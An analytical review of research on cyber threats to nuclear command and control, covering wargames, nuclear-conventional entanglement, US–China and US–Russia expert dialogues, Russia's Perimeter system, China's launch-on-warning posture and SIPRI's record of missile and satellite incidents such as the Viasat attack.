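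Schneider's follow-up, *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, could fill some of these gaps. It gave teams two moves instead of one and tested the layout of early-warning networks and cyber vulnerabilities in the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons.

### Do cyberattacks cause escalation?

States have hacked one another for decades with very little fighting as a result. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) reviews evidence from collections of real incidents, studies of cyber operations during wars, surveys and games. In general, crises with cyberattacks are no more violent than those without, and the attacks sometimes seem to calm matters. Researchers have suggested that this is because the damage is usually temporary, people react less emotionally to it than to bombs, and the attacks are too difficult and unreliable to be of much use as threats.

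Other scholars doubt that we can infer much about a nuclear crisis from this record. In 2017, the political scientist Joshua Rovner argued that states which use cyber weapons publicly suffer few consequences. Buchanan (2017) rejected the argument in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*. Healey and Jervis (2020) take a middle position in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*. They think cyber conflict can release pressure in calm times, but in a severe crisis it may tempt a state to strike early, because cyber weapons work best as a surprise.

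Collections of past cyber incidents are good evidence about ordinary hacking but not about attacks on NC3. They contain few if any known cases in which one nuclear power tried to disable another's ability to retaliate, so the rarity of escalation in them can't show how such a case would end. Gartzke and Lindsay accept the sceptics' view of most cyber operations, so the dispute is narrower than it first appears.

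One of the sceptics' findings may point to an added danger. Many players in the 2023 game used their cyber weapon because they thought it less escalatory than the alternatives. If real leaders also regard hacking as a mild option, they may be more willing to hack a rival's nuclear forces, and the rival may see the attack as much more serious than they do.

Schneider's 2026 article offers a theory and reports no new experiment. Schneider attributes part of the disagreement to the layout of nuclear networks, arguing that an attack has more predictable effects on a network with a few central hubs than on one with many connected parts.

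| Layout of the network | Separate from conventional forces | Shared with conventional forces |
|---|---|---|
| A few large hubs, few connections | Deliberate nuclear attack is the main risk | Inadvertent escalation is the main risk |
| Many small parts, many connections | Safest, but slow and expensive | Accidental nuclear use is the main risk |

An attacker that is sure it can disable a few separate hubs may be tempted to strike first. James Acton has studied in detail the danger of entanglement, which arises when nuclear and conventional forces share hubs. More connections make the system harder to disable but also harder to understand.

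Schneider prefers duplicate hubs and overlapping routes, despite the cost. Lin's warning about complexity is a reason to prefer simpler systems. The two aims are partly compatible, since a network can have several independent routes that are each simple. But every extra route needs its own equipment and maintenance, and someone has to decide which route to trust when they deliver conflicting information.

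Schneider also argues that the most dangerous attacks are those that make operators distrust their data, because such attacks are easier to carry out than disabling a command centre and could lead to accidental nuclear use. It is plausible that they are easier, but there is little evidence that they could lead to accidental use. Schneider acknowledges that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspected a cyber vulnerability. In the 2023 game, too, the players who doubted their own systems were mostly the more careful ones.

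## Russia and China: shared systems and joint expert studies

The entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces could make an ordinary act of war look like an attack on a country's nuclear weapons. James Acton, co-director of the nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, explained how in "Escalation through Entanglement", a 2018 article in the journal International Security. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives a shorter version of the argument and applies it to the United States, Russia and China.

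In a conventional war with NATO, Russia might attack American satellites to help its non-nuclear missiles get past missile defences in Europe, because the satellites alert those defences to launches. The same satellites would also warn the United States of a nuclear attack, so to Americans, as Acton puts it in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war."

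The United States might then bomb Russia's anti-satellite weapons, perhaps striking deeper inside the country than before, or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Russia, which had only been trying to win a conventional battle, might now fear for its own nuclear forces, put bombers on alert and move mobile missiles out of their bases. Those moves would seem to confirm what the Americans suspected.

Acton calls the American mistake in this example "misinterpreted warning" and describes two other routes to escalation. In crisis instability, a state fears that it is about to lose its nuclear weapons and feels pressure to use them first. The "damage-limitation window" applies mainly to the United States, which plans to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as it can if a war turns nuclear. It would need sophisticated sensors and communications to find mobile missiles. If it were losing those sensors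 and communications, it might decide to act before it lost the chance, even if it didn't expect an immediate nuclear attack.

The idea dates back to at least 1991, when Barry Posen published *Inadvertent Escalation*, which the Atlantic Council (2021) counts among the most important works on it. Acton's *For Better or For Worse* (2019) gives four reasons why the risk is growing. Non-nuclear weapons are better able to damage command systems, and more of those systems serve both nuclear and non-nuclear forces. The United States has also cut back-up equipment since the Cold War to save money, and the United States, Russia and China are all developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on the enemy's command systems.

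### What each country shares

| Country | Shared equipment or bases | Why an enemy might attack in a conventional war |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Early-warning satellites and radars; communications | To get conventional missiles past missile defences |
| Russia | Early-warning radars that also track satellites; submarine ports and bomber bases | To protect its own satellites; to destroy conventional ships and aircraft |
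| China | Missiles with nuclear and conventional versions; bases that run both; possibly command networks | To stop conventional missile attacks |

The evidence is strongest for the United States, because its government acknowledges that its early-warning satellites and radars also help defend against conventional missiles. In 2019 Acton thought only one of the large American warning radars, at Fylingdales in Britain, was likely to play much part in such a defence. Conventional missiles with longer ranges would give the other radars a similar role and make them targets too.

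The United States has little fear that Russia or China could destroy its whole arsenal in a first strike, so for now the main danger is that Washington would misread an attack on its warning system. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States threatened a possible nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Acton thinks the threat was disproportionate and that enemies might dismiss it as bluster.

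Russia discloses less, but outsiders can see some of the sharing. Its early-warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might attack them to protect American satellites. Submarines with and without nuclear weapons share some Russian ports, and nuclear-capable bombers share bases with other aircraft. In *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), the Russian experts Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov attribute this mixing to cost and administrative convenience rather than any plan to shield the conventional forces.

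The three Russians also consider what would happen if Russia lost its early-warning satellites in a war. Russia might conclude from the loss that an attack on its nuclear forces was coming and begin the sequence for launching its land-based missiles. Under standard procedures, it would probably not fire until ground radars had confirmed the attack or an enemy had destroyed the radars. The second condition is worrying because the United States might have conventional military reasons to attack both the satellites and the radars, and doing so could look like the start of a nuclear strike.

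The evidence on China's command system is the weakest. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and some Chinese missile bases have both nuclear and conventional brigades. Acton and colleagues infer that some nuclear and conventional command equipment may also be located together, but they don't establish that the networks are shared. Almost all Chinese analysts trust China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but foreign officials are more sceptical, so they might mistake a move to protect Chinese missiles for preparation to fire them.

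In the Chinese chapter of *Entanglement*, Tong Zhao and Li Bin say that protecting conventional forces was not China's reason for mixing them with nuclear ones. China has since found the mixing useful, because an enemy may hesitate to bomb a missile that might be nuclear. The risk of escalation is therefore part of the arrangement's appeal, which gives China a reason not to separate its forces.

Most Russian and Chinese strategists don't consider inadvertent escalation a serious risk. Russian military thinkers tend to assume that any use of nuclear weapons would be deliberate. Some Chinese experts suspect that Americans stress the danger to discredit China's military modernization. Acton argues that this confidence makes escalation more likely, because leaders who think it improbable take few precautions and may read ambiguous events in the worst light. He may be right, but the claim is hard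 to test, because on this reasoning the risk is real whether or not strategists worry about it.

The best evidence would come from a real attack on forces shared between nuclear and conventional missions. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukrainian drones damaged some of its nuclear-capable bombers in 2025, which is mildly reassuring. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to see the attack as preparation for a Ukrainian nuclear strike.

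### Why spying looks like an attack

A cyber operation against a shared system also risks what Buchanan calls the cybersecurity dilemma. The target can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack, because the same access serves both. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) quotes a veteran cyber operator as saying "when you are in, you are in".

Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, explains that investigating a piece of malicious software might not help, because leaders in a crisis may have to decide before anyone works out what it can do. Even proof that the software could only collect data wouldn't remove the threat, because the intruder could deliver something more harmful through the same flaw until the target finds and repairs it.

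States have good defensive reasons to spy on NC3, such as checking that a rival is not preparing to fire. High-resolution satellites in low orbit can't watch one place all the time, whereas an intruder in a command network might be able to follow events continuously. But knowing where mobile missiles are would also help a state destroy them, so the target might be alarmed even if it were certain that the intruder was only spying.

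A cyberattack on NC3 could also be hard to detect. Acton argues that a state that knows this could reasonably suspect an attack without seeing any sign of one. No event would settle that suspicion in the way that a false warning of incoming missiles is settled when none land.

Suspicion can also change how people interpret an ordinary fault. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning link breaks down by itself on one day in 100, and that in peacetime an enemy has a one in 100,000 chance of disabling it on any given day. If the link fails, the cause is about 1,000 times more likely to be a fault than an attack. If leaders in a war put the daily chance of such an attack at one in 100, the two causes will seem equally likely to them. Operators may add to the confusion by blaming a hacker for their own mistake because that is easier than admitting it.

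Software aimed at a conventional network might also spread by accident to a nuclear one. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft, missiles or other systems that can deliver both conventional and nuclear weapons, and these systems could connect the two networks.

The target might also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke said the government "assumed" that Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. The case is good evidence that officials under pressure blame the enemy they already have in mind, but weaker evidence about nuclear escalation, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

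Acton doubts that hackers could permanently shut down a state's nuclear forces, since all nuclear-armed states probably have several ways to send orders. At most, a cyberattack might be a "pause button" that delayed a launch. Fear of such an attack could still cause escalation, but the evidence on this differs between countries. Zhao and Li report that Chinese analysts are well aware that their command system may be vulnerable, especially to cyber intrusion.

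Russian experts disagree. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov judged that Russia's nuclear command systems were isolated, well protected and probably not vulnerable to cyberattack, although they thought the radio links to satellites were more exposed. At about the same time, Sergei Rogov, another senior Russian scholar, called cyber weapons "probably the most dangerous development" among the new non-nuclear threats. According to news reports, Russia has created cyber defence units for its nuclear forces. This suggests that its military takes the threat seriously, but the units would be a sensible precaution even if the systems had no known weakness.

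### Carnegie's study with Chinese experts

The paper by Levite and colleagues came out of four years of work by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a Chinese think tank whose cyber research centre advises senior policymakers. The teams held four working meetings and two larger seminars between 2017 and 2019, as well as more than ten online seminars. They checked the final text word by word in English and Chinese.

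The American side consulted Robert Schmidle, a retired general and former deputy commander of US Cyber Command, and John Davis, a former Pentagon cyber official. The Chinese side consulted a scholar at the military's National Defense University and two researchers from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear warheads. Li Bin was one of the paper's seven authors and Tong Zhao was an adviser. Both had also written with Acton, so some agreement between the paper and his work is likely.

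The participants used only public information and concentrated on four types of scenario:

| What happens | How it could lead to escalation |
|---|---|
| One side spies inside the core of the other's NC3 | The target takes the intrusion as preparation for war |
| One side spies on a shared or supporting system, such as a power supply, perhaps without knowing its nuclear role | The target makes the same mistake |
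| One side attacks a shared or supporting system without meaning to affect nuclear forces | The attack weakens the target's nuclear forces, or seems intended to |
| A fault or human error occurs when mistrust and fear of cyberattack are high | The target blames the other side, or adopts a riskier practice such as launch on warning |

The first three scenarios involve a real intrusion, but the last requires only suspicion of one. Levite and colleagues give no probabilities and, unlike Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer in their work on the United States, don't develop the scenarios into detailed stories. This makes it harder to judge whether a particular chain of events is believable, but it also avoids implying that anyone knows which chain is likely.

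The study's Chinese participants mainly feared that the United States wanted to be able to destroy or disable China's nuclear forces in a first strike. The American participants worried less about a Chinese nuclear attack than about Chinese use of force against neighbours, some of them American allies. The United States bases its policy towards Russia on the principle that each country is vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons, but it has not accepted this principle with China. That makes it harder to persuade China that an intrusion is harmless.

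The American and Chinese experts also disagreed about what should come first. The Americans wanted China to admit that it had offensive cyber weapons and to explain who controlled them. They feared that Chinese operators had too much freedom and might be acting without political leaders' knowledge. The Chinese thought that, without trust, requests for such details were another form of spying. They were also alarmed by the American policy of "defending forward", which means disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, and by American cyber operations against North Korean missiles.

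The Chinese participants generally favoured a no-attack pledge. The Americans generally opposed it because they thought it could weaken deterrence and doubted that China would keep its word. The Americans were more enthusiastic about a commitment to control hackers outside both governments, but the Chinese doubted that this was feasible in the political climate.

The Chinese participants believed that China was the weaker cyber power and that American officials understood it had no intention of disabling the American arsenal. They might therefore underestimate how threatening Chinese spying would look in Washington. American experts doubted both China's weakness and its restraint, and would consider an intrusion into American NC3 a grave threat. A Chinese official who shared the participants' beliefs could approve a spying operation as a minor risk.

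Levite and colleagues learned much less about how the Chinese system works. They write that China "may already be using" one command system for its nuclear and conventional missiles, and that its long-range radars may serve both kinds of force. They suggest that China keep NC3's internet access "relatively" low, which may imply that some connection exists but doesn't establish it. For the United States, they cite officials who said that a planned network linking all the armed services would be "intertwined" with NC3.

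The joint expert studies contain little information about how quickly China could fire its missiles. They mostly describe how fear of cyberattack might lead a government to attach warheads to missiles in advance, let local commanders fire them, or adopt launch on warning. Chinese participants said that American restraint in cyberspace would reduce the pressure on China to expand its arsenal and raise its alert levels, which is evidence that some Chinese experts connect cyber threats with nuclear readiness.

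### NTI's dialogue with Russian experts

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) began its dialogue with Russian experts in Moscow in 2019, with talks about its earlier study of American systems. The group met online in 2020 and 2021. NTI published the results in September 2023, after Russia invaded Ukraine, so governments would have to act on them in a more hostile period than when the experts met.

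Nine participants were from the United States and Britain, and ten were from Russia. The Russians included Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, and Yuri Ryzhikh, a retired colonel who worked for a Russian space company. Half of the Russians, including Esin and Rogov, came from one Moscow institute that studies the United States and Canada. Four of the Western participants worked for or advised NTI, and two others, Andrew Futter and Herb Lin, had taken part in its 2018 study.

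The group considered three kinds of attack, all of which also appear in NTI's 2018 study: direct attacks on nuclear systems, tampering or spying in the supply chain, and attacks on communications. In one communications scenario, someone hacks a control system that serves both conventional and strategic weapons and sends false signals up the chain of command. In another, one of the two countries finds spying software planted by a third and mistakes it for a "time bomb" left by the other. These dangers are similar to those in the Carnegie study, even though Russia has a much larger arsenal than China.

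Unlike Carnegie, NTI published a single position for the whole group and didn't record who disagreed. Participants commented on a draft but did not have to endorse everything in it, so readers can't tell which ideas the Russians supported or whether anyone objected. The Russian side may have leaned towards people who already took the problem seriously. It included Rogov, who had called cyber weapons perhaps the most dangerous new threat, but not Arbatov, Dvorkin or Topychkanov, who thought Russia's command systems were probably safe.

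The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed that the two governments stay out of each other's nuclear systems, separate nuclear from conventional systems where possible, improve cybersecurity, communicate more in crises, require a leader's approval for the riskiest cyber operations, and stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, with a possible exception for attacks that severely damage NC3. That exception is large, because attacks on NC3 are the most likely to make a government consider a nuclear response.

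The two dialogues differ on how much spying matters. NTI argues that neither country would lose much if it stopped collecting intelligence inside the other's NC3, because the intelligence would probably not be decisive. Levite and colleagues consider such intelligence highly valuable, especially signs that a rival is preparing a nuclear strike. Their view seems more realistic, because governments would have little reason to risk an intrusion if the information were of little use.

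NTI also describes an earlier attempt to prevent false warnings by sharing data. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would exchange warning data on missile launches around the clock. The centre never opened because it was held up by disputes over taxes and legal liability and by Russian concern about American missile defences. A second attempt in 2009 also failed.

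Joint studies are a good way to discover what each side fears and what it wrongly assumes about the other. This matters to Acton's argument because a government may act on a false belief about its rival's intentions. But the participants are scholars and retired officers, who would not make the decisions in a crisis, and they couldn't inspect a network or test a radar. If a Chinese or Russian expert says that a system is isolated, the others have to take it on trust. NTI acknowledges that even governments might find a promise to stay out of each other's systems "very difficult, or even impossible" to verify.

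### Perimeter

According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), a command centre for Russia's strategic nuclear forces normally manages the use of the weapons once the highest political and military leaders have decided. Russia also has a back-up command system, Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand". It is meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack kills those leaders or their decision can't get through.

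A 1995 incident shows how the normal system works. Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and the command network, known as Kazbek, set off an alert on the three briefcases that link the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, President Yeltsin held an emergency conference with his advisers and watched the rocket's path on a screen. The crisis ended after about eight minutes.

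Levite and colleagues write that Russia developed and tested Perimeter in the late 1970s and early 1980s and "presumably" deployed it. Former Soviet officers, notably Valery Yarynich, have described how it was supposed to work. Leaders would activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the high command, authority would pass to a small crew in a protected bunker. The crew could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

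Sources mainly disagree about whether a person has to make the final decision to launch under Russia's Perimeter system. The Moscow Times (2020) cites reports that Perimeter would trigger missile launches automatically, and Levite and colleagues also describe the launch as automatic. In Yarynich's account, the bunker crew still has to choose. Both descriptions could be partly right if people decide whether to send the command rockets but the missiles then fire without further human action. Outsiders don't know whether Russia has changed the crew's role since Soviet times.

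There is some evidence that Perimeter is still in use, but it is weak. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* reproduces a Russian news headline that Perimeter "has been modernized", from coverage of remarks by Esin, who later joined the NTI dialogue. In 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however advanced it already was. He was speaking about command and control in general, so his remarks are not evidence of any particular change to Perimeter.

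Perimeter could reduce the cyber risk of launching on warning by giving leaders who trust it less reason to do so, since retaliation would be possible even after they were dead. But it could also add a risk, because a cyberattack that cut off the high command could create one of the conditions for passing authority to the bunker. If the system were fully automatic, false sensor data might meet the remaining conditions. A human crew would offer some protection because its members might doubt the data, but they would have few ways to check it.

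### China's move towards launch on warning

In 2019 Acton wrote that China appeared to be considering launch on warning. He thought China was more likely to adopt this posture temporarily in a crisis than to maintain it every day. The Pentagon's annual report on China, published in December 2025, contains much stronger evidence that China is building the necessary equipment.

The Pentagon calls the Chinese version an "early warning counterstrike". It judges that China "probably made progress" towards this ability in 2024 and will keep training for it through the rest of the decade, according to a passage quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. In Erickson's (2025) summary of the technical findings, China's early-warning satellites can reportedly detect an incoming long-range missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command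 centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars could then confirm the warning, which would give China a form of dual phenomenology.

China launched two more of these satellites in 2024 and early 2025, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report*. In December 2024 its forces fired several long-range missiles in quick succession, and The Washington Times (2025) reports this as a sign that they could do the same from silos in a war. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports that the Pentagon thinks China has probably put missiles in more than 100 silos at three sites. The Pentagon estimated the Chinese stockpile at a little over 600 warheads in 2024 and expected more than 1,000 by 2030.

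If the satellites gave an alert four minutes after launch, China's leaders and missile crews would have roughly 26 minutes before a missile with a 30-minute flight time arrived. For a submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight time, they would have roughly 11 minutes. They would need part of that time to check the warning, reach a decision and send the order.

These findings come from a rival government, which qualifies many of them with words such as "probably" and "likely". Mark Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official and not the Schneider who ran the wargame, argues in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* that the Pentagon has a poor record of judging how fast China's arsenal is growing. Korda (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon report's nuclear section is shorter than before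 because it concentrates on new information. A missing topic therefore doesn't mean that the Pentagon has changed its assessment.

There is fairly good evidence that China wants to be able to launch on warning, since its satellites, radars, loaded silos and rapid-launch training all fit that purpose. The evidence about what it would actually do is weaker. China could have the equipment without keeping its missiles ready every day, and the missiles in its silos may not have warheads attached.

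A Chinese shift to launching on warning would make cyber risks more serious. A forged alert could then be enough to trigger a launch, whereas a false warning alone should not lead to one if China waits for an attack to land before retaliating. The loss of a warning satellite could also persuade leaders that they had little time left.

Acton also warned that conventional hypersonic gliders would give China's warning satellites a role in conventional war, because satellites can probably detect these very fast weapons better than ground radars can. The United States would then have a reason to attack the satellites just when China might be relying on them to decide whether to fire its nuclear missiles.

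## SIPRI's record of cyber incidents involving missiles and satellites

The joint studies with Russian and Chinese experts mostly cover what each side fears. Past incidents are another way to judge the danger, and SIPRI's *Mapping Cyber-related Missile and Satellite Incidents and Confidence-Building Measures* (Saalman, Saveleva Dovgal and Su, 2023) lists 14 of them between 1962 and 2023. It then traces the steps that states took to reassure one another.

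SIPRI uses "cyber" very broadly, for anything that involves a computer. The record includes incidents that allegedly involved a computer and carried a threat of destruction or of a military response, through either interference with satellites or a false missile alarm. A mistake at a radar station can therefore appear in the same list as a foreign intelligence operation. All the sources are public, and many are press reports.

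Saalman and colleagues sort the cases by cause into human error, malfunction and deliberate attack. Sorting them by the kind of system affected as well gives this result:

| Cause | Nuclear weapons or their warning systems | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | American radar station, 1962; American warning computers, 1979 | Public alert in Hawaii, 2018 |
| Malfunction | American warning messages, 1980; Soviet warning satellite, 1983; missiles in Wyoming, 2010 | None |
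| Deliberate attack | None | ROSAT research satellite, 1997–98; satellite operators and defence contractors, 2018; Viasat broadband, 2022; Ukrainian infrastructure, 2022; Russian space agency, 2022; Starlink satellite internet, 2022; Russian broadcasters, 2023; Russian satellite company Dozor-Teleport, 2023 |

All five nuclear cases were accidents, while the eight attacks were on non-nuclear systems. The attack on Dozor-Teleport perhaps came closest to a nuclear system, because the company's customers included Russian military units. Saalman and colleagues report no effect on nuclear forces.

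Some of the attacks are also less certain than the list suggests. ROSAT, an X-ray satellite, suffered permanent damage in 1998 after its instrument pointed at the Sun. Saalman and colleagues first write that an "allegedly Russian" hacker "reportedly" changed its control code, but in their conclusions they treat its remote control as fact. They call another case the "Roscosmos satellite compromise", although they found no evidence that the hackers got beyond the Russian space agency's documents to its satellite control systems.

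The three causes can overlap. The 1980 false alarms count as a malfunction because a chip failed, but the GAO blamed that period's failures on procedural errors and software design. The Viasat attack was deliberate, but it began with misconfigured equipment.

### The false alarm of November 1979

Simulated data set off this alarm when it reached NORAD's live system. Saalman and colleagues blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive, one of their sources, calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. In the Archive's account, NORAD was using the simulation to test its computers when the data "inexplicably" reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

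Saalman and colleagues describe the remedy as a separate centre for training operators, but the GAO's auditors describe it as a place to develop and test software away from the live system. The remedy fits the Archive's version better, because keeping the test and live systems apart was a sensible precaution if nobody knew how the false data had crossed over.

The simulated attack also appeared on screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, and the control centres for land-based missiles received a preliminary warning. At least ten fighters took off, along with the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Officers then checked the raw satellite data and the radars, found no sign of an attack and cancelled the alert.

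Like the 1980 alarms, the incident shows that false data can start inside the warning system while every sensor is working. The simulation was NORAD's own, so the incident isn't evidence that an outsider could have put the data there.

Five days after the error, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about the warning at the time. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him.

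After the false alarms of June 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own readiness. An unnamed defence official could not assure them that this wouldn't happen. A false warning can therefore do harm even if its recipients soon recognize the mistake, because their precautions may already have alarmed the other side.

### The Viasat attack

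On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack cut off tens of thousands of users of KA-SAT, a satellite that provides broadband in Europe. Viasat, the American company that owns the satellite, gives the most direct account in its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). Shortly after 3 a.m. UTC, modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. About an hour later, large numbers of modems across Europe began dropping off the network, and Viasat did not see them try to reconnect.

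An intruder got in through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that controlled customers' modems, and sent genuine management commands that overwrote data the modems needed to connect. The satellite was unharmed. The modems were recoverable, but replacing them was often quicker, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 new ones.

Saalman and colleagues write that the flood of traffic delivered the destructive software, but Viasat says the damaging commands came through the management network. *Cyber Crossover and Its Escalatory Risks for Europe*, a companion paper by the same researchers that SIPRI published in September 2023, repeats a security company's description of the incident as a supply-chain attack. That description is misleading if it means tampering before installation, because the modems were already in use and Viasat found no sign of earlier interference.

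The attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere. It disrupted emergency services in France, and operators in Germany lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, which kept running. (The November paper puts the number of turbines at about 3,000.)

In May 2022 the United States, Britain, the European Union and others blamed Russia. Britain's cybersecurity agency judged that Russian military intelligence was almost certainly responsible. The public evidence is circumstantial, mainly the timing and some similarities to earlier malware linked to the same service, but the governments also had intelligence they didn't publish.

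It is less clear how much the attack helped the invasion. Ukraine's army and police used some of the affected modems. Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, initially described a "really huge loss in communications" at the start of the war, but said that September that the effect on military communications had not been huge. Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp, who assessed the attack for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, accept his later account. They say that Ukrainian forces relied mainly on landlines and that the authorities restored satellite and internet connections within two days. Ukraine had a reason to play down the damage, but the later account is plausible because its forces could use landlines.

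The Viasat attack is good evidence that a nuclear-armed state will disrupt an opponent's satellite communications at the start of a war. It is also a clear example of a common-cause failure, since thousands of modems controlled through the same management network failed together. But that part of the network served mainly households, and government customers on the same satellite whom Viasat managed directly kept their service. The attack is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone could break into a military network built to carry nuclear orders, though it supports having a second route that doesn't depend on the first.

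Because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, the attack also can't show how a nuclear-armed state would react to losing a system that its nuclear forces shared with other users.

### Spillover in Europe

In the companion paper, SIPRI's researchers examine nine cases, including Viasat, in which criminal methods and military aims overlap. Shortly before the invasion, for example, someone attacked Ukrainian government computers with data-destroying software disguised as ransomware. Another destructive program, FoxBlade, hit organizations in Ukraine and appeared in Latvia and Lithuania, both NATO members. A White House official reportedly asked Microsoft to share details of the code with European governments in case it spread further.

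The researchers warn that such incidents could turn into a wider conflict if an attacker disguises a military operation as a crime, volunteers attack without a government's control, damage crosses borders, or a state answers a cyberattack with physical force. Disguising an operation as a crime makes it easier to blame the wrong country. In 2020, ransomware shut down much of a hospital in Düsseldorf, apparently by mistake, since the ransom note was addressed to a university. Early reports blamed Russians, but the attackers turned out to be Ukrainian.

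The best evidence for the risk of physical retaliation is what officials said after hackers claimed to have broken into the Russian space agency in March 2022. Its head, Dmitry Rogozin, denied the claim but said that disabling any country's satellites would be a cause for war. Later that year, a Russian diplomat told a United Nations meeting that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" might become a legitimate target for retaliation. Such threats are easy to make, and Rogozin didn't command any forces. Still, a war would be hard to confine to the countries fighting it if each side regarded commercial satellites as military targets.

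None of the nine cases involved a nuclear weapon or its command system. The paper is more useful for understanding the civilian networks that armed forces also use, and how many countries an attack on one such network can affect.

### Missing incidents

Saalman and colleagues see a trend towards deliberate attacks since 2018, though they acknowledge that their list probably misses unreported cases. Seven of the eight attacks date from 2018 or later, but six of those seven come from two years of the war in Ukraine, when journalists and security companies were watching closely and some hackers were eager to advertise their attacks.

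Nuclear incidents become public much more slowly. The National Security Archive notes that false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 remained almost unknown for many years. A brief American false alarm in May 1980 became public only in 2012, when the Archive published a declassified memorandum. SIPRI's list contains no nuclear malfunction after 2010, possibly because recent ones are still secret. The apparent shift from accidents to attacks may therefore partly reflect how quickly each kind of event becomes public.

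The number of incidents also depends on how serious an event must be to count. Hart and Goldwater report that from January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences on detections that might have meant a threat to North America, and four at the next level of seriousness. Saalman and colleagues list two of those four. The other two may not have counted as computer incidents, because one began when a radar misread a falling rocket body and the other began with a real Soviet training launch. NORAD estimated that its equipment produced two or three false messages a year, which would mean 20 to 30 in a decade, and the list has one entry of that kind.

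Secret intrusions are a more serious omission, since neither the intruder nor the victim has much reason to reveal them. The list could contain no attacks on NC3 even if there had been several. It is much better for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

The list also gives little support to the researchers' claim that these incidents have had a "catalytic impact" on escalation. None of the 14 descriptions includes a state retaliating because of the incident. In the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, people checked the warning or waited for confirmation, and the danger passed. Saalman and colleagues are more convincing when they write that some of these cases could have ended in violence if an automated system had controlled the response.

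### Wan on escalation across several domains

Modern wars can combine attacks on land, at sea and in the air with disinformation and operations in space and cyberspace. Wan (2026) argues in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a SIPRI paper, that such combinations create new routes to nuclear use.

The argument starts from the premise that cyber operations and precise conventional weapons can now put nuclear forces at risk, and that states without nuclear weapons also have these capabilities. Some nuclear-armed states have meanwhile widened the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons. In 2024 Russia extended its doctrine to cover aggression by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear-armed one. North Korea had adopted a similar provision in 2022.

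Wan also points out that governments have little experience of conflict in space or cyberspace. If a state moved a satellite close to one that served both conventional and nuclear forces, the two sides might disagree about how threatening this was, and so might ministries in the same government. A government might also tolerate individual cyberattacks on its power grid but eventually treat them together as a use of force. Wan uses the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025 to argue that false information adds to the confusion.

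Wan's main example is Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Ukraine used 117 drones, each costing a few thousand dollars at most, and appeared to target the long-range aircraft that had been firing cruise missiles at it. Some of those aircraft could also carry nuclear weapons, so an attack with a conventional military purpose left Russia with fewer usable nuclear bombers.

The drones physically damaged or destroyed aircraft. This was not a cyberattack on NC3, and Wan reports no intrusion into Russia's warning, command or communications systems. The attack is still relevant because it shows that a state without nuclear weapons can reduce a nuclear-armed state's forces.

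The size of the reduction is uncertain. Wan cites an estimate of 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers, but it comes from a 2 June article on the Russian website Pravda.ru, too soon for a careful count. Wan's judgment that the attack "effectively undermined" Russia's nuclear forces also seems too strong. Russia lost some of its ability to deliver nuclear weapons by air, but the attack didn't hit its missile submarines or land-based missiles, so Russia could still retaliate.

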